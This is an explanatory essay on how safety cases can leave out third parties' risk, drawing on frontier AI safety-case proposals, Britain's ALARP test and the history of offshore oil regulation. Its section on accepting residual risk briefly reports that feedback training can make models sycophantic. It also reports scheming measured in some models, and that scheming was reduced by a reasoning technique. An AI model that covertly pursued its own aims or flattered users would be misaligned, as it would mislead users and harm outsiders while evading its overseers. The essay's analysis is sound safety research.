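# Externalities in AI safety cases: whose risk a developer's safety argument protects

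## What a safety case is, and whose risk it can leave out

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, a customer or the organisation's own board reads it before the system goes into service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil, railways, military aircraft, carmaking and healthcare later adopted them. In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

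Suppose a company runs driverless taxis from a city's main railway station. Its engineers argue that passengers are acceptably safe because the cabin passed its crash tests, the doors cannot open at speed, and no passenger came to harm in a year of trials. All of this may be true and enough to support the conclusion, but it doesn't address the risk to pedestrians outside the station, who never booked a taxi and could be run over by one. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) works through a hypothetical service of this kind. It counts pedestrians, local residents and human taxi drivers among the people who carry the service's risks, and a correct argument about passenger safety can leave out all of them.

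### From claim to evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how the method might carry over to AI. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim, usually that some risk stays below a set level. The arguments break this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and each sub-claim ultimately rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result. The scope gives the context and assumptions, including which version of the system the case covers, who may use it and how long the argument holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the case's author persuades them otherwise.

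Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Claims branch downwards, through stated steps of reasoning, into smaller claims and finally into references to evidence, with context and assumptions attached at the side.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model would be unable to cause serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below certain red lines. As evidence, the developer supplies evaluation results, a report from outside testers who attacked the model, expert opinion on where the red lines should lie, and a forecast of how far later improvements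 could raise the model's capabilities. The scope includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model. Once the model exceeds that buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues stress that the sketch is only an illustration, but its objective applies to deaths per event rather than total deaths. A model that contributed to five hundred separate accidents in a year, with three deaths in each, would still meet it, since no single accident comes near 1,000 deaths. A regulator could add further objectives. But the presumption that a system is unsafe protects people only against the harms that the top claim covers, and somebody has to choose that claim before testing starts.

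### Who decides, who benefits, who bears the risk

In economics, an externality is a cost or risk that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision and receive no compensation. In a safety case, the externality to look for is in the residual risk, the risk that nearly always remains after all chosen safety measures are in place. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant, where the chance of a radiological spill is never quite zero.

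Standard risk analysis is poorly suited to identifying who bears that remaining risk. Engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and neither changes when the harm falls on a different person. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes a supplement. The analyst first sorts the people concerned into three roles: those who decide, those who benefit and those who bear the risk. One person can hold several roles, and the analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations.

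Three roles can be divided among people or groups in five ways, from one holding all three to a different one holding each. In the table, each letter stands for a different person or group.

| Decides | Benefits | Bears the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A climber on a solo route |
| A | B | B | A surgeon operating on an unconscious patient |
| A | B | A | A living donor who gives a kidney to a stranger |
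| A | A | B | A factory owner who vents fumes over the neighbours |
| A | B | C | A ministry that sends chemical trains past a village to supply a distant city |

An externality is possible in the bottom two rows, where the people who bear the risk neither decide nor benefit. The surgeon's patient had no say either, but the operation is for the patient's own good. Real cases fit the table less neatly. The pedestrian outside the station might gain from cleaner air and more careful driving, which would make her partly a beneficiary too. That gain has to be shown with evidence, and Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

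Imposing an externality isn't necessarily wrong. Driving to the shops puts strangers at risk, and if each of them had a right against any such risk, hardly anyone could do anything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Allowing a risk whenever total benefits exceed total harms is also flawed, because it lets the convenience of many outweigh the injuries of a few. The three-role test by itself therefore does little to settle which risks are acceptable, but it shows where a justification is needed and who is owed one.

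Hansson's method can also reveal problems that a technical review misses. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, applied it to services that process transactions in bulk for the Ethereum blockchain. Existing catalogues listed the technical weaknesses of these services but had little on who held power over whom. The study found that in about 86 percent of 129 projects, operators could change the governing software immediately, without giving users time to withdraw their money. Those users had at least chosen the service, unlike a third party, meaning someone who faces a system's risks but is not its developer, its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) or its user.

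Experts judge that much of the risk from AI in general falls on people outside the industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how vulnerable 272 specialists think seven groups are to AI's risks. They rated users and "affected stakeholders", a group that includes members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, as the most vulnerable. They rated suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data as the least vulnerable, except to some risks, such as cyberattacks and environmental harm. These ratings are opinions about exposure and sensitivity, not measurements of past harm.

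### The power to accept what remains

In safety engineering, the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, usually decides when a system is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues, who also use the term "risk owner", describe the usual sequence. The developer identifies the hazards, eliminates those it can, makes the others less likely or less severe, and documents what it did. The risk owner then either accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. In British law, the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule limits this choice by requiring the owner to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

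Feakins and colleagues' worked example for frontier AI concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model picks up relevant knowledge from training data too vast for the developer to filter completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, which works imperfectly, and also trains it to reason about its safety rules before it answers. But training on human feedback can make a model sycophantic, or inclined to flatter users and agree with them. They write that the risk owner may then choose to "own" the added sycophancy.

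Owning a risk here means being responsible for it. Users receive the flattery, and when a user acts on bad advice, the consequences may reach family, colleagues or patients. Feakins and colleagues treat scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, in the same way. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported cutting it from over 10 percent to under 1 percent with the same reasoning technique, and what remains may count as residual risk that the developer accepts. A company would suffer if its model schemed, but so might many people who have never dealt with the company.

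Having an owner accept a risk is sensible because it makes someone in particular answerable for it afterwards. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also includes, a little earlier, the principle that affected stakeholders, "e.g. regulators, users and developers", must decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. The two principles are compatible only if something communicates the stakeholders' decision to the owner and binds the owner to it. In nuclear power, a regulator does that by approving the safety case before granting a licence. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Their examples of stakeholders also omit third parties, unless the regulator represents them.

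### What frontier developers publish

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already issue documents that serve some of the purposes of a safety case. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what safeguards it will apply. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, sixteen companies had promised a framework and four had published one. A system card describes a particular model's tests and safeguards. A risk report sets out the dangers a developer sees in its models and the evidence on each.

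Frameworks, system cards and risk reports each fall short of the definition of a safety case. A framework covers a whole company, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer also can't just show that it followed its framework. It would have to justify the framework and explain why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to release. System cards come closer, since many arguably contain an inability argument, but readers have to piece it together themselves. A risk report may contain excellent evidence without its author claiming that the evidence is sufficient. Some researchers don't see that as a flaw. Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection Feakins and colleagues discuss, would rather have developers collect evidence than build a case for a conclusion.

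Feakins and colleagues extend their criticism to the research literature on safety cases for frontier AI, most of which concentrates on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. They want the safety argument to begin before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

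These documents are better than the taxi company's argument in one respect, which is that they are mainly about harm to outsiders. Buhl and colleagues define risks to society as significant harm to large groups of people, and they exclude a company's own legal, financial and reputational risks. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would be third parties. It is less clear whether the documents cover harms below the catastrophic level. One influential 2024 proposal, by Joshua Clymer and others, sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues, who criticise the proposal, ask whether a flaw such as a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it crosses that threshold, and who decides.

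### Why the developer holds the pen

The practical case for letting developers write the argument is strong. They know the system, have most of the expertise, and can choose tests that suit a new model where a fixed rule might already be out of date. Buhl and colleagues add that writing an argument down opens it to scrutiny, because a reviewer can point to the sub-claim that fails and anyone can see which conclusions no longer hold if a safeguard stops working. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though practitioners mostly believe that they do.

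The same knowledge lets the author frame the argument in its own favour. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which three of the same researchers co-wrote, bases its advice to policymakers on several assumptions, including that frontier developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices and that their incentives are not aligned with the public interest. Both can be true, and Schuett and colleagues conclude that developers should have latitude in how they meet broad principles while regulators and other outside parties closely monitor how they use that latitude.

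Much then depends on who sets the objectives. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically do so where the law requires a safety case, but developers may set their own. When they do, reviewers should examine the choice of objectives as well as the proof that the system meets them. A missing group is harder to spot than a weak claim, because a reviewer can check the claim against its evidence but has nothing to check for a group the safety case never mentions. Members of that group cannot easily object either, because safety cases are often long and technical and may not be fully public. The omission need not be deliberate. Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015) observe in *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety* that engineers' contracts set limits that do not necessarily match the boundaries of their ethical responsibility. An engineer whose contract covers only a taxi's passengers can do that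 job well without ever considering the people at the crossing.

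## British law on risk moved from one group to another

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to protect their staff and anyone else their work puts at risk, including people with whom they have no contract. Risk specialists usually call this standard ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Britain's main workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies the same test under either name.

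Safety measures often move risk as well as reducing it. A fan that clears fumes from a workshop blows them towards people outside. British regulators have had to decide how an employer should account for the risk moved to others.

### One scale for risk, one for sacrifice

The ALARP test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave a measure out only if it can show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

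This test favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, where a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, an employer has to adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to spend more than the benefits are worth. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be.

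No court has fixed the ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's rules of thumb for this ratio, which it calls the disproportion factor, date from its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, costs can be up to three times the benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the multiple is about two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. An employer's ability to pay is irrelevant, because HSE wants struggling and rich firms to face the same standard.

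### Who goes on the scale

Asquith's description doesn't specify whose risk belongs on the scale, but under HSE's guidance the employer must count the risk to its own employees, other workers and members of the public, including the local community that an explosion on the site would affect.

HSE assesses the risk to each group by considering a hypothetical person, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. For a major hazard, this might be a child who is always at home in the house closest to the site. An employer may need several hypothetical people to cover different populations, such as healthy adults and the young. Using hypothetical people makes it harder to dismiss a risk on the grounds that the nearest house is empty during working hours.

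*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE circular that has since been withdrawn, told inspectors of hazardous installations to judge risks to workers separately from risks to everyone else where appropriate. Both had to be ALARP, so a site could not make up for poor protection of its neighbours by protecting its workers well. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a similar approach in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its October 2025 guide for inspectors, which says nuclear operators should consider each exposed group, including the public and different groups of workers.

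HSE also gives extra weight to societal risk, the risk of many people dying at once, on the grounds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. An earlier version of the circular, *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, treated an accident killing fifty or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable. A hazard that kills people one at a time, over many years and a wide area, does not get this extra weight.

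The same document lists features of hazards that tend to worry the public, including risks and benefits falling on different people, which is close to an externality. HSE dealt with this concern when it drew up regulations, but did not expect a company to include it in the comparison for a particular site. Only societal risk went into that comparison, so a company could make it correctly without considering whether the risks and benefits were fairly distributed.

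### When a safety measure moves the risk

HSE's rule on transferred risk depends on whether the hazard stays the same. If it does, the employer subtracts the added risk to the other group from the benefit of the measure. In HSE's example, a workshop installs mechanical exhaust ventilation, so the workers breathe in fewer fumes but the public outside breathes in more.

If the measure creates a different hazard, the employer has to control the new hazard separately. For example, builders attach scaffold fans, which are projecting platforms, to catch falling objects before they hit passers-by, but the scaffolders who put them up may fall. The employer has to provide the fans and also make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable. If the risk to the scaffolders would still be greater than the risk to passers-by when both are properly controlled, the employer should leave the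 fans out.

The rule for a shared hazard protects the neighbours less than it may seem to, because a large gain for workers can outweigh a smaller loss for the people outside, who receive nothing in return. The employer's separate duty to the public does protect them. Even after the ventilation has passed the test, the employer must consider what more it could reasonably do for the people breathing the exhaust.

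HSE's circulars also limited how much of the transferred risk an employer had to count. In the earlier circular's example, a company stops storing a dangerous substance on its site and has road tankers deliver it as needed. This moves some of the risk to people along the route, but the company had to consider that risk only to the extent of its control over it. The later circular kept this limit and used the example of a company that replaces bulk storage with drums, which lowers the risk to people off the site but raises it for the operators who change the drums. A company has far more control over its own drum store than over a public road, so the limit matters most when the risk leaves the site.

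### A filter that only the neighbours need

Suppose 100 people work in a workshop where fumes give each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in any year. Ventilation would cut this to 1 in 100,000 but would expose 5,000 neighbours to an added risk of 1 in 1,000,000 each.

The ventilation avoids 100 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.009 deaths a year among the workers and adds 5,000 × 0.000001 = 0.005 deaths a year among the neighbours. An employer who ignores the neighbours would claim a benefit of 0.009 deaths avoided a year, while one who follows HSE's rule could claim only 0.004.

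HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and at twice that for cancer. If the fumes cause cancer, each death avoided is worth £2,673,600. Suppose the ventilation costs £25,000 a year, and a filter on the exhaust costs another £20,000 and removes all of the neighbours' added risk. Assume also that the disproportion factor is 2 throughout, so the law requires a measure if it costs no more than twice its benefit.

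| Option | Yearly cost | Cost ÷ benefit, counting workers only | Cost ÷ benefit, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation without a filter | £25,000 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Ventilation with a filter | £45,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Filter added to existing ventilation | £20,000 | No benefit | 1.5 |

When the employer counts everyone, ventilation alone fails the test because the harm to the neighbours cancels more than half of its benefit, but ventilation with a filter passes. Under HSE's guidance, an employer must choose the option that leaves the least risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, so this employer has to install both. If the ventilation is already running, the employer has to add the filter.

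A safety case that covers only the workers leads to a different decision. The ventilation looks like good value, but the filter appears to cost £20,000 a year and prevent no deaths. The case's author would have no reason to list the filter as an option, and a reviewer who checked every figure would find nothing wrong.

The result depends on the inputs. If the fumes caused a fatal illness other than cancer, the filter would cost about three times its benefit, and with a factor of 2 the law would not require it. But an employer can only make that argument if the calculation includes the neighbours.

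### Two designs can both be ALARP

Counting everyone still doesn't settle who should bear the risk that remains. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013), in *Interpreting ALARP*, show why with an informal mathematical version of the test. Let R be the total risk of a design and C its cost. Design *p* is ALARP if no alternative design *q* has a lower total risk and is either cheaper or, if it costs more, satisfies the following condition (with the signs rearranged here for readability):

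(R*p* − R*q*) ÷ (C*q* − C*p*) > k

The left side is the risk reduction per extra pound spent, and the spending is obligatory when that reduction exceeds k. Since R is the total risk, designs with the same cost and the same R either all pass or all fail, however they spread the risk.

Suppose that no filter exists for the workshop's fumes and that the employer can choose between two systems at the same price. A strong fan leaves each worker with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and each neighbour with 1 in 1,000,000, as before. A weaker fan with a taller chimney leaves each worker with 5 in 100,000 and each neighbour with 2 in 10,000,000. Both systems lead to an expected 0.006 deaths a year, but five-sixths of those deaths are among the neighbours with the strong fan and among the workers with the weaker one. If no better system is available at a reasonable cost, both are ALARP, and the employer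 decides which group bears most of the risk.

Menon and colleagues offer two principles for such choices. Under "fairness in outcome", the goal is similar levels of risk, so the group facing the most risk gets priority. Here that group is the workers, which favours the strong fan. Under "fairness in improvement", the goal is to reduce every group's risk at least somewhat. Neither fan achieves this, because both leave the neighbours worse off. Menon and colleagues think the second principle may suit cases where one group can justifiably face more risk than another. They give the example of a nuclear plant, where society usually accepts a higher risk for workers than for the public.

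The law doesn't require employers to follow either principle. As Menon and colleagues point out, it doesn't even require them to look for alternatives with the same total risk. An employer that considered only the strong fan, and showed that no reasonable measure would reduce the total risk further, would have met its duty without noticing that it had chosen between workers and neighbours.

Dividing a system between several teams can also hide such choices. Menon and colleagues studied real safety cases from several industries and found that authors commonly argue that a whole system is ALARP because each hazard is. This doesn't follow, because a measure against one hazard can worsen another. For example, a precaution against fire on a submarine can raise the risk of drowning.

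They also describe a military system with one team responsible for training and another for operations. More realistic training makes operations safer but is itself more dangerous. If both teams can see the overall risk, they can agree to that trade and justify it. If each team has to prove that its own part is ALARP without knowing about the other's, it may shift risk to the other team without realising, and the overall risk may not be ALARP.

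### What the calculation leaves out

The 1974 Act covers health, safety and welfare. Environmental damage, which matters greatly in offshore oil, is covered only by other legislation, such as the regulations on major accident hazards. The Act does not obviously cover financial losses to outsiders either, although ONR considers it usually appropriate to include clean-up and other economic harm in the cost of an accident that reaches beyond a nuclear site.

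HSE also requires an employer to count a safety measure's benefits to workers, the public and the wider community, but allows it to count only the costs it bears itself. This prevents a company from citing other people's inconvenience as a reason not to act, which generally helps the people at risk. It also means the comparison leaves out burdens the measure places on others, such as a closed footpath or noise that keeps residents awake.

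ONR expects neighbouring nuclear sites to consider the risks they pose to each other, but one site cannot count another's costs when it argues that a measure is too expensive. ONR excludes from the ALARP balance any risks and sacrifices outside an operator's own undertaking. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) acknowledges that operators do not have to consider how their safety measures affect other operators' programmes. The government plans to have the Ministry of Defence and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority manage risk across their whole portfolios instead. ONR can already consider the wider balance of risk in its own decisions, even though operators cannot do so in their ALARP arguments.

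Employers also supply most of the numbers. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year and the plant has a 25-year life, eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would not have to spend more than about £93,000. According to HSE's withdrawn circular, estimates of how often such events occur can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, that limit would be about £930,000.

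HSE has some safeguards against estimates that favour the employer. Its inspectors challenge costs that look excessive, and they usually expect the employer to show how the result changes under different assumptions. An employer can't rely on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to avoid established good practice.

But HSE's inspectors usually compare what an employer does with good practice rather than make such a calculation, and both versions of the circular warned that for onshore industries "most guidance does not adequately deal with risks to the public". An employer could therefore follow the guidance and still neglect people outside the workplace. Employers probably neglect the public this way more often than through faulty calculations, although HSE gives no figures for either.

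### Plans to change the test

The gross disproportion test may not last, at least in the nuclear industry. The words do not appear in the 1974 Act, and the law firm Burges Salmon quotes a judgment in a later case, Baker v Quantum, that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton recommended replacing it. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) sets out the proposed alternative, a proportionality test that would cover the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, relevant policy, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

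The last factor would let benefits to society, such as low-carbon electricity, count against a measure that protects the people nearby. The taskforce also wanted the government to direct that risks at or below a "broadly acceptable" level be treated as ALARP unless there are strong reasons otherwise. At present, ONR rarely pursues improvements at that level, but the operator still has a duty to make them.

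In March 2026, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry while maintaining protection for workers and the public. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. 39 Essex Chambers thinks that the taskforce's version of the test could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. The employer's duty to fit the workshop's filter could therefore depend on the wording that Parliament chooses, because the filter costs one and a half times what it saves and each neighbour's added risk is one in a million.

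## Offshore oil: from protecting the crew to protecting the sea and the coast

The duty in the 1974 Act covers anyone an employer's work puts at risk. An offshore operator also needs a safety case that the regulator has accepted, but for more than twenty years that case had to argue only for the safety of people on and around the installation. Damage to the sea became part of the argument in 2015, five years after an American oil spill that cost people on shore billions of dollars.

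### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental Petroleum operated about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to lead a public inquiry.

In Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the energy secretary John Wakeham summarises Cullen's findings. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe and had not prepared its workers for a major emergency. More of the men in the living quarters might have survived if someone had told them to get out any way they could. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, but the inspection system put too little emphasis on checking how Occidental managed safety.

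Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one was that every operator should write a safety case for each installation. In a later debate, Wakeham said each safety case would have to demonstrate an adequate system for managing safety, control of the risks "to personnel" from major hazards, a temporary refuge, and a way to evacuate everyone (Hansard, 1991).

Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which licensed oil production, to HSE. The department and its successors kept responsibility for pollution, so different regulators were now responsible for the people on a platform and the water around it.

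### What the 1992 safety case had to show

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* put Cullen's main recommendation into law. An operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a "major accident" and show that the resulting risks to people were ALARP. The regulations counted five kinds of event as major accidents:

- a fire, explosion or release of a dangerous substance that killed or seriously injured someone on the installation or working in connection with it
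- major damage to the installation's structure, or a loss of stability
- a helicopter collision with the installation
- a failure of divers' life support, or an accident with a diving bell
- any other work accident that killed or seriously injured five or more of these workers

This covered contractors and divers as well as the operator's own staff. But an oil leak that hurt nobody and left the platform intact did not count as a major accident, however much of the coast it polluted. HSE accepted a safety case once it was satisfied with the "case for health and safety".

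There were good reasons to concentrate on the crew. Barrell (1992), the head of HSE's new offshore division, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that offshore workers were "exceptionally vulnerable" because they were isolated and an accident could escalate quickly around them. Unlike a chemical plant, a platform far out at sea also has no residents nearby.

Other laws dealt with pollution. By 2011, the energy department regulated it through detailed rules, many of them European, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency was responsible for cleaning up oil at sea. Operators had to assess the environmental effects of major projects and prepare oil pollution emergency plans, but these documents were separate and went to different officials.

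The safety case seems to have worked well for the people it covered. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compared the risks to offshore workers, but not to the sea, on thirteen installations before and after the improvements planned in their safety cases. Expected deaths across all thirteen fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three older platforms accounted for most of the reduction. These were predictions based on operators' own figures, not counts of accidents, and HSE acknowledged that other rules and new technology had probably contributed.

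HSE estimated the industry's costs through the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. Managers generally supported the system but complained about bureaucracy. Drilling companies doubted that rules prompted by a fire on a production platform were relevant to them.

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced the 1992 regulations but still defined a major accident by harm to workers and damage to the installation. HSE's guide to the 2005 regulations described their primary aim as protecting the offshore workforce.

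### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean operated under contract to BP. The rig sank two days later, after the survivors had left, and oil flowed from the Macondo well beneath it for 87 days. The US government estimated that 4.9 million barrels escaped. A federal judge later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the sea.

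Most of the people who lost money had nothing to do with the rig. At one point the government had closed about 37 percent of federal Gulf waters to fishing. Federal and state officials estimated that the public lost more than 16 million days of boating, fishing and beach visits, worth about $693 million. By 2012, a claims facility that BP funded had paid $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses.

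US law didn't require a British-style safety case, so this wasn't a failure of one. The Review Panel's *Offshore Oil and Gas in the UK* (2011), which examined the lessons for Britain, describes the American approach as largely prescriptive, with officials setting detailed technical requirements, whereas British regulators set goals and made operators show how they would meet them. American investigators criticised the US regulator as understaffed and too weak to stand up to the industry, and recommended a risk-based system similar to Britain's safety case.

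A British safety case might have made the accident less likely, even if it covered only the crew. The Review Panel thought the fundamental causes of the spill were failings that HSE would have regulated in Britain, and keeping a well under control protects both the crew and the coast. But once the crew has left, protecting them no longer protects the coast. The crew left the Deepwater Horizon within hours, and the spill continued for almost three more months.

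A safety case about people on board has little reason to cover equipment for sealing a well after they have left. At the time of the accident, Britain had no quick way to stop such a leak either. The industry then developed capping devices, but these were not part of any installation, so the Review Panel recommended finding a way to regulate them.

Leaving out the people outside can change which precautions look worthwhile, as with the workshop's filter. At HSE's 2003 value for preventing a death, the eleven deaths on the rig come to about £15 million, while BP eventually put its total costs at about $65 billion. That figure includes fines and legal costs, so it isn't a measure of the damage, but the gap is enormous. A second set of shear rams, the blades that cut through a drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency, might cost too much if only the crew's safety counts but easily be worth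 buying if harm to the coast counts too.

### The cap on damages and the final bill

Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for a spill from an offshore well had to pay all the clean-up costs, but its liability for other damages, such as lost fishing income, was capped at $75 million. The claims facility alone paid more than 80 times that amount. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules.

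Soon after the spill, BP said it would not rely on the cap, and under pressure from President Obama it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. In a settlement that became final in 2016, BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion, including up to $5.9 billion for the economic losses of five states and their local governments.

To the extent that BP compensated people, their losses became a cost to the company rather than an externality. But this depended on BP being rich enough to pay and willing to waive the liability cap before a court had ruled on it. A smaller company could have fought for the cap or gone bankrupt, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining losses. Proposed liability caps for AI developers raise the same problem.

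Britain had a similar problem with ability to pay. Licence holders were jointly liable for the environmental and economic consequences of a spill, and an industry scheme would pay if an operator defaulted. After the Gulf spill, the scheme raised its limit from $120 million to $250 million per incident, on the assumption that a company could cap a leaking well within 30 days. For high-risk deepwater wells, the Review Panel wanted cover for a 90-day leak, since drilling a relief well typically takes that long. According to IMechE, the mechanical engineers' institution, a committee of MPs also warned that unclear liability law could leave taxpayers with the bill.

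### How the sea entered the safety case

The EU responded with Directive 2013/30/EU, which set minimum standards for offshore safety. Before granting a licence, authorities had to consider whether the applicant could pay for the damage it might cause. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reported that companies would need evidence of "adequate provision" for their potential liabilities. This requirement applies to the licence, so an operator doesn't have to prove it can pay as part of the safety case.

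Britain changed the safety case through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. HSE now had to assess safety cases jointly with the government minister responsible for the offshore environment. The regulations also widened the definition of a major accident to include "loss of well control", dangerous events that could have killed someone but didn't, and "any major environmental incident" caused by one of the other listed events, except a diving accident.

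Under that condition, the safety case covers environmental damage only from accidents that could also endanger the crew. A blowout that pollutes the sea counts because it could also kill people on the platform. The regulations treat a normally unattended platform as if it had people on board, so an operator can't avoid the requirement by removing the crew. But a slow leak that could never endanger anyone on board would not count, even if it caused serious pollution, and other environmental laws would have to deal with it.

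| Consequence of an accident | In the 1992 definition? | In the 2015 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A fire kills a worker | Yes | Yes |
| A fire could have killed workers but injures nobody | Only if it badly damages the installation | Yes, if the potential was significant |
| A blowout seriously damages marine life | No | Yes |
| A slow leak that never endangers the crew damages marine life | No | No |
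| Fishing crews and hotels lose income | No | No |

The last row matters most to people on shore. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, guidance from the industry's trade body, lists the protection of "coastal economies" among the aims of the 2015 regulations. But the definition refers only to significant harm to the environment as described in an earlier EU directive on environmental liability, which gives private parties no right to compensation. Fishing crews and hotel owners benefit when an operator prevents a spill, but the operator doesn't have to include their losses in its argument.

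A safety case protects only those its top claim names, so under the 1992 regulations HSE could reject one because the crew's refuge was inadequate, but not because a blowout would ruin a fishing port. Changing this required a different top claim, rather than better evidence or a stricter reviewer.

The old claim still applies in some places. According to the explanatory note to the 2015 regulations, the 2005 regulations remain in force in internal waters, such as estuaries, on the landward side of the territorial sea. Installations there are the closest to shore, but the 2005 regulations define a major accident without reference to the environment.

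### Objections, and whether the change worked

The European Commission had originally proposed a regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state. Its main features closely followed the British system, according to Mondaq's *European Commission proposes regulation on safety of offshore oil and gas production*, and the industry would bear most of the cost. British industry bodies objected that operators would have to rewrite almost 300 documents that HSE had already approved, and that this would divert people from "front line safety challenges" to paperwork, Out-Law reported.

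Webb, then chief executive of Oil & Gas UK, called the Commission's assessment of the proposal's impact fundamentally flawed. The industry had an obvious interest in avoiding the expense, but SHP Online also quoted an organiser from Unite, a union representing offshore workers, who feared the regulation would "set offshore safety back years". Both wanted to raise standards elsewhere in Europe without disrupting a system they thought already worked. The EU settled on a directive, which let each country decide how to meet the minimum standards. Out-Law's *Oil and gas industry welcomes provisional deal on EU offshore installation safety* reported that the industry was pleased. Its objections had mostly been about duplication and control from Brussels, rather than about protecting the sea.

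It is harder to tell whether the wider scope changed what operators did. Estimates of spill risk before and after 2015, comparable to HSE's 1995 figures for deaths, are hard to find. Even if such estimates showed a fall in risk, the safety case might not be the cause, because Britain had tightened its pollution controls soon after the Gulf spill through measures that didn't require a change to the safety case. The energy department set out to increase its environmental inspectors from 7 to 19 and their annual inspections from 60 to 150, and it made operators plan for an uncontrolled blowout.

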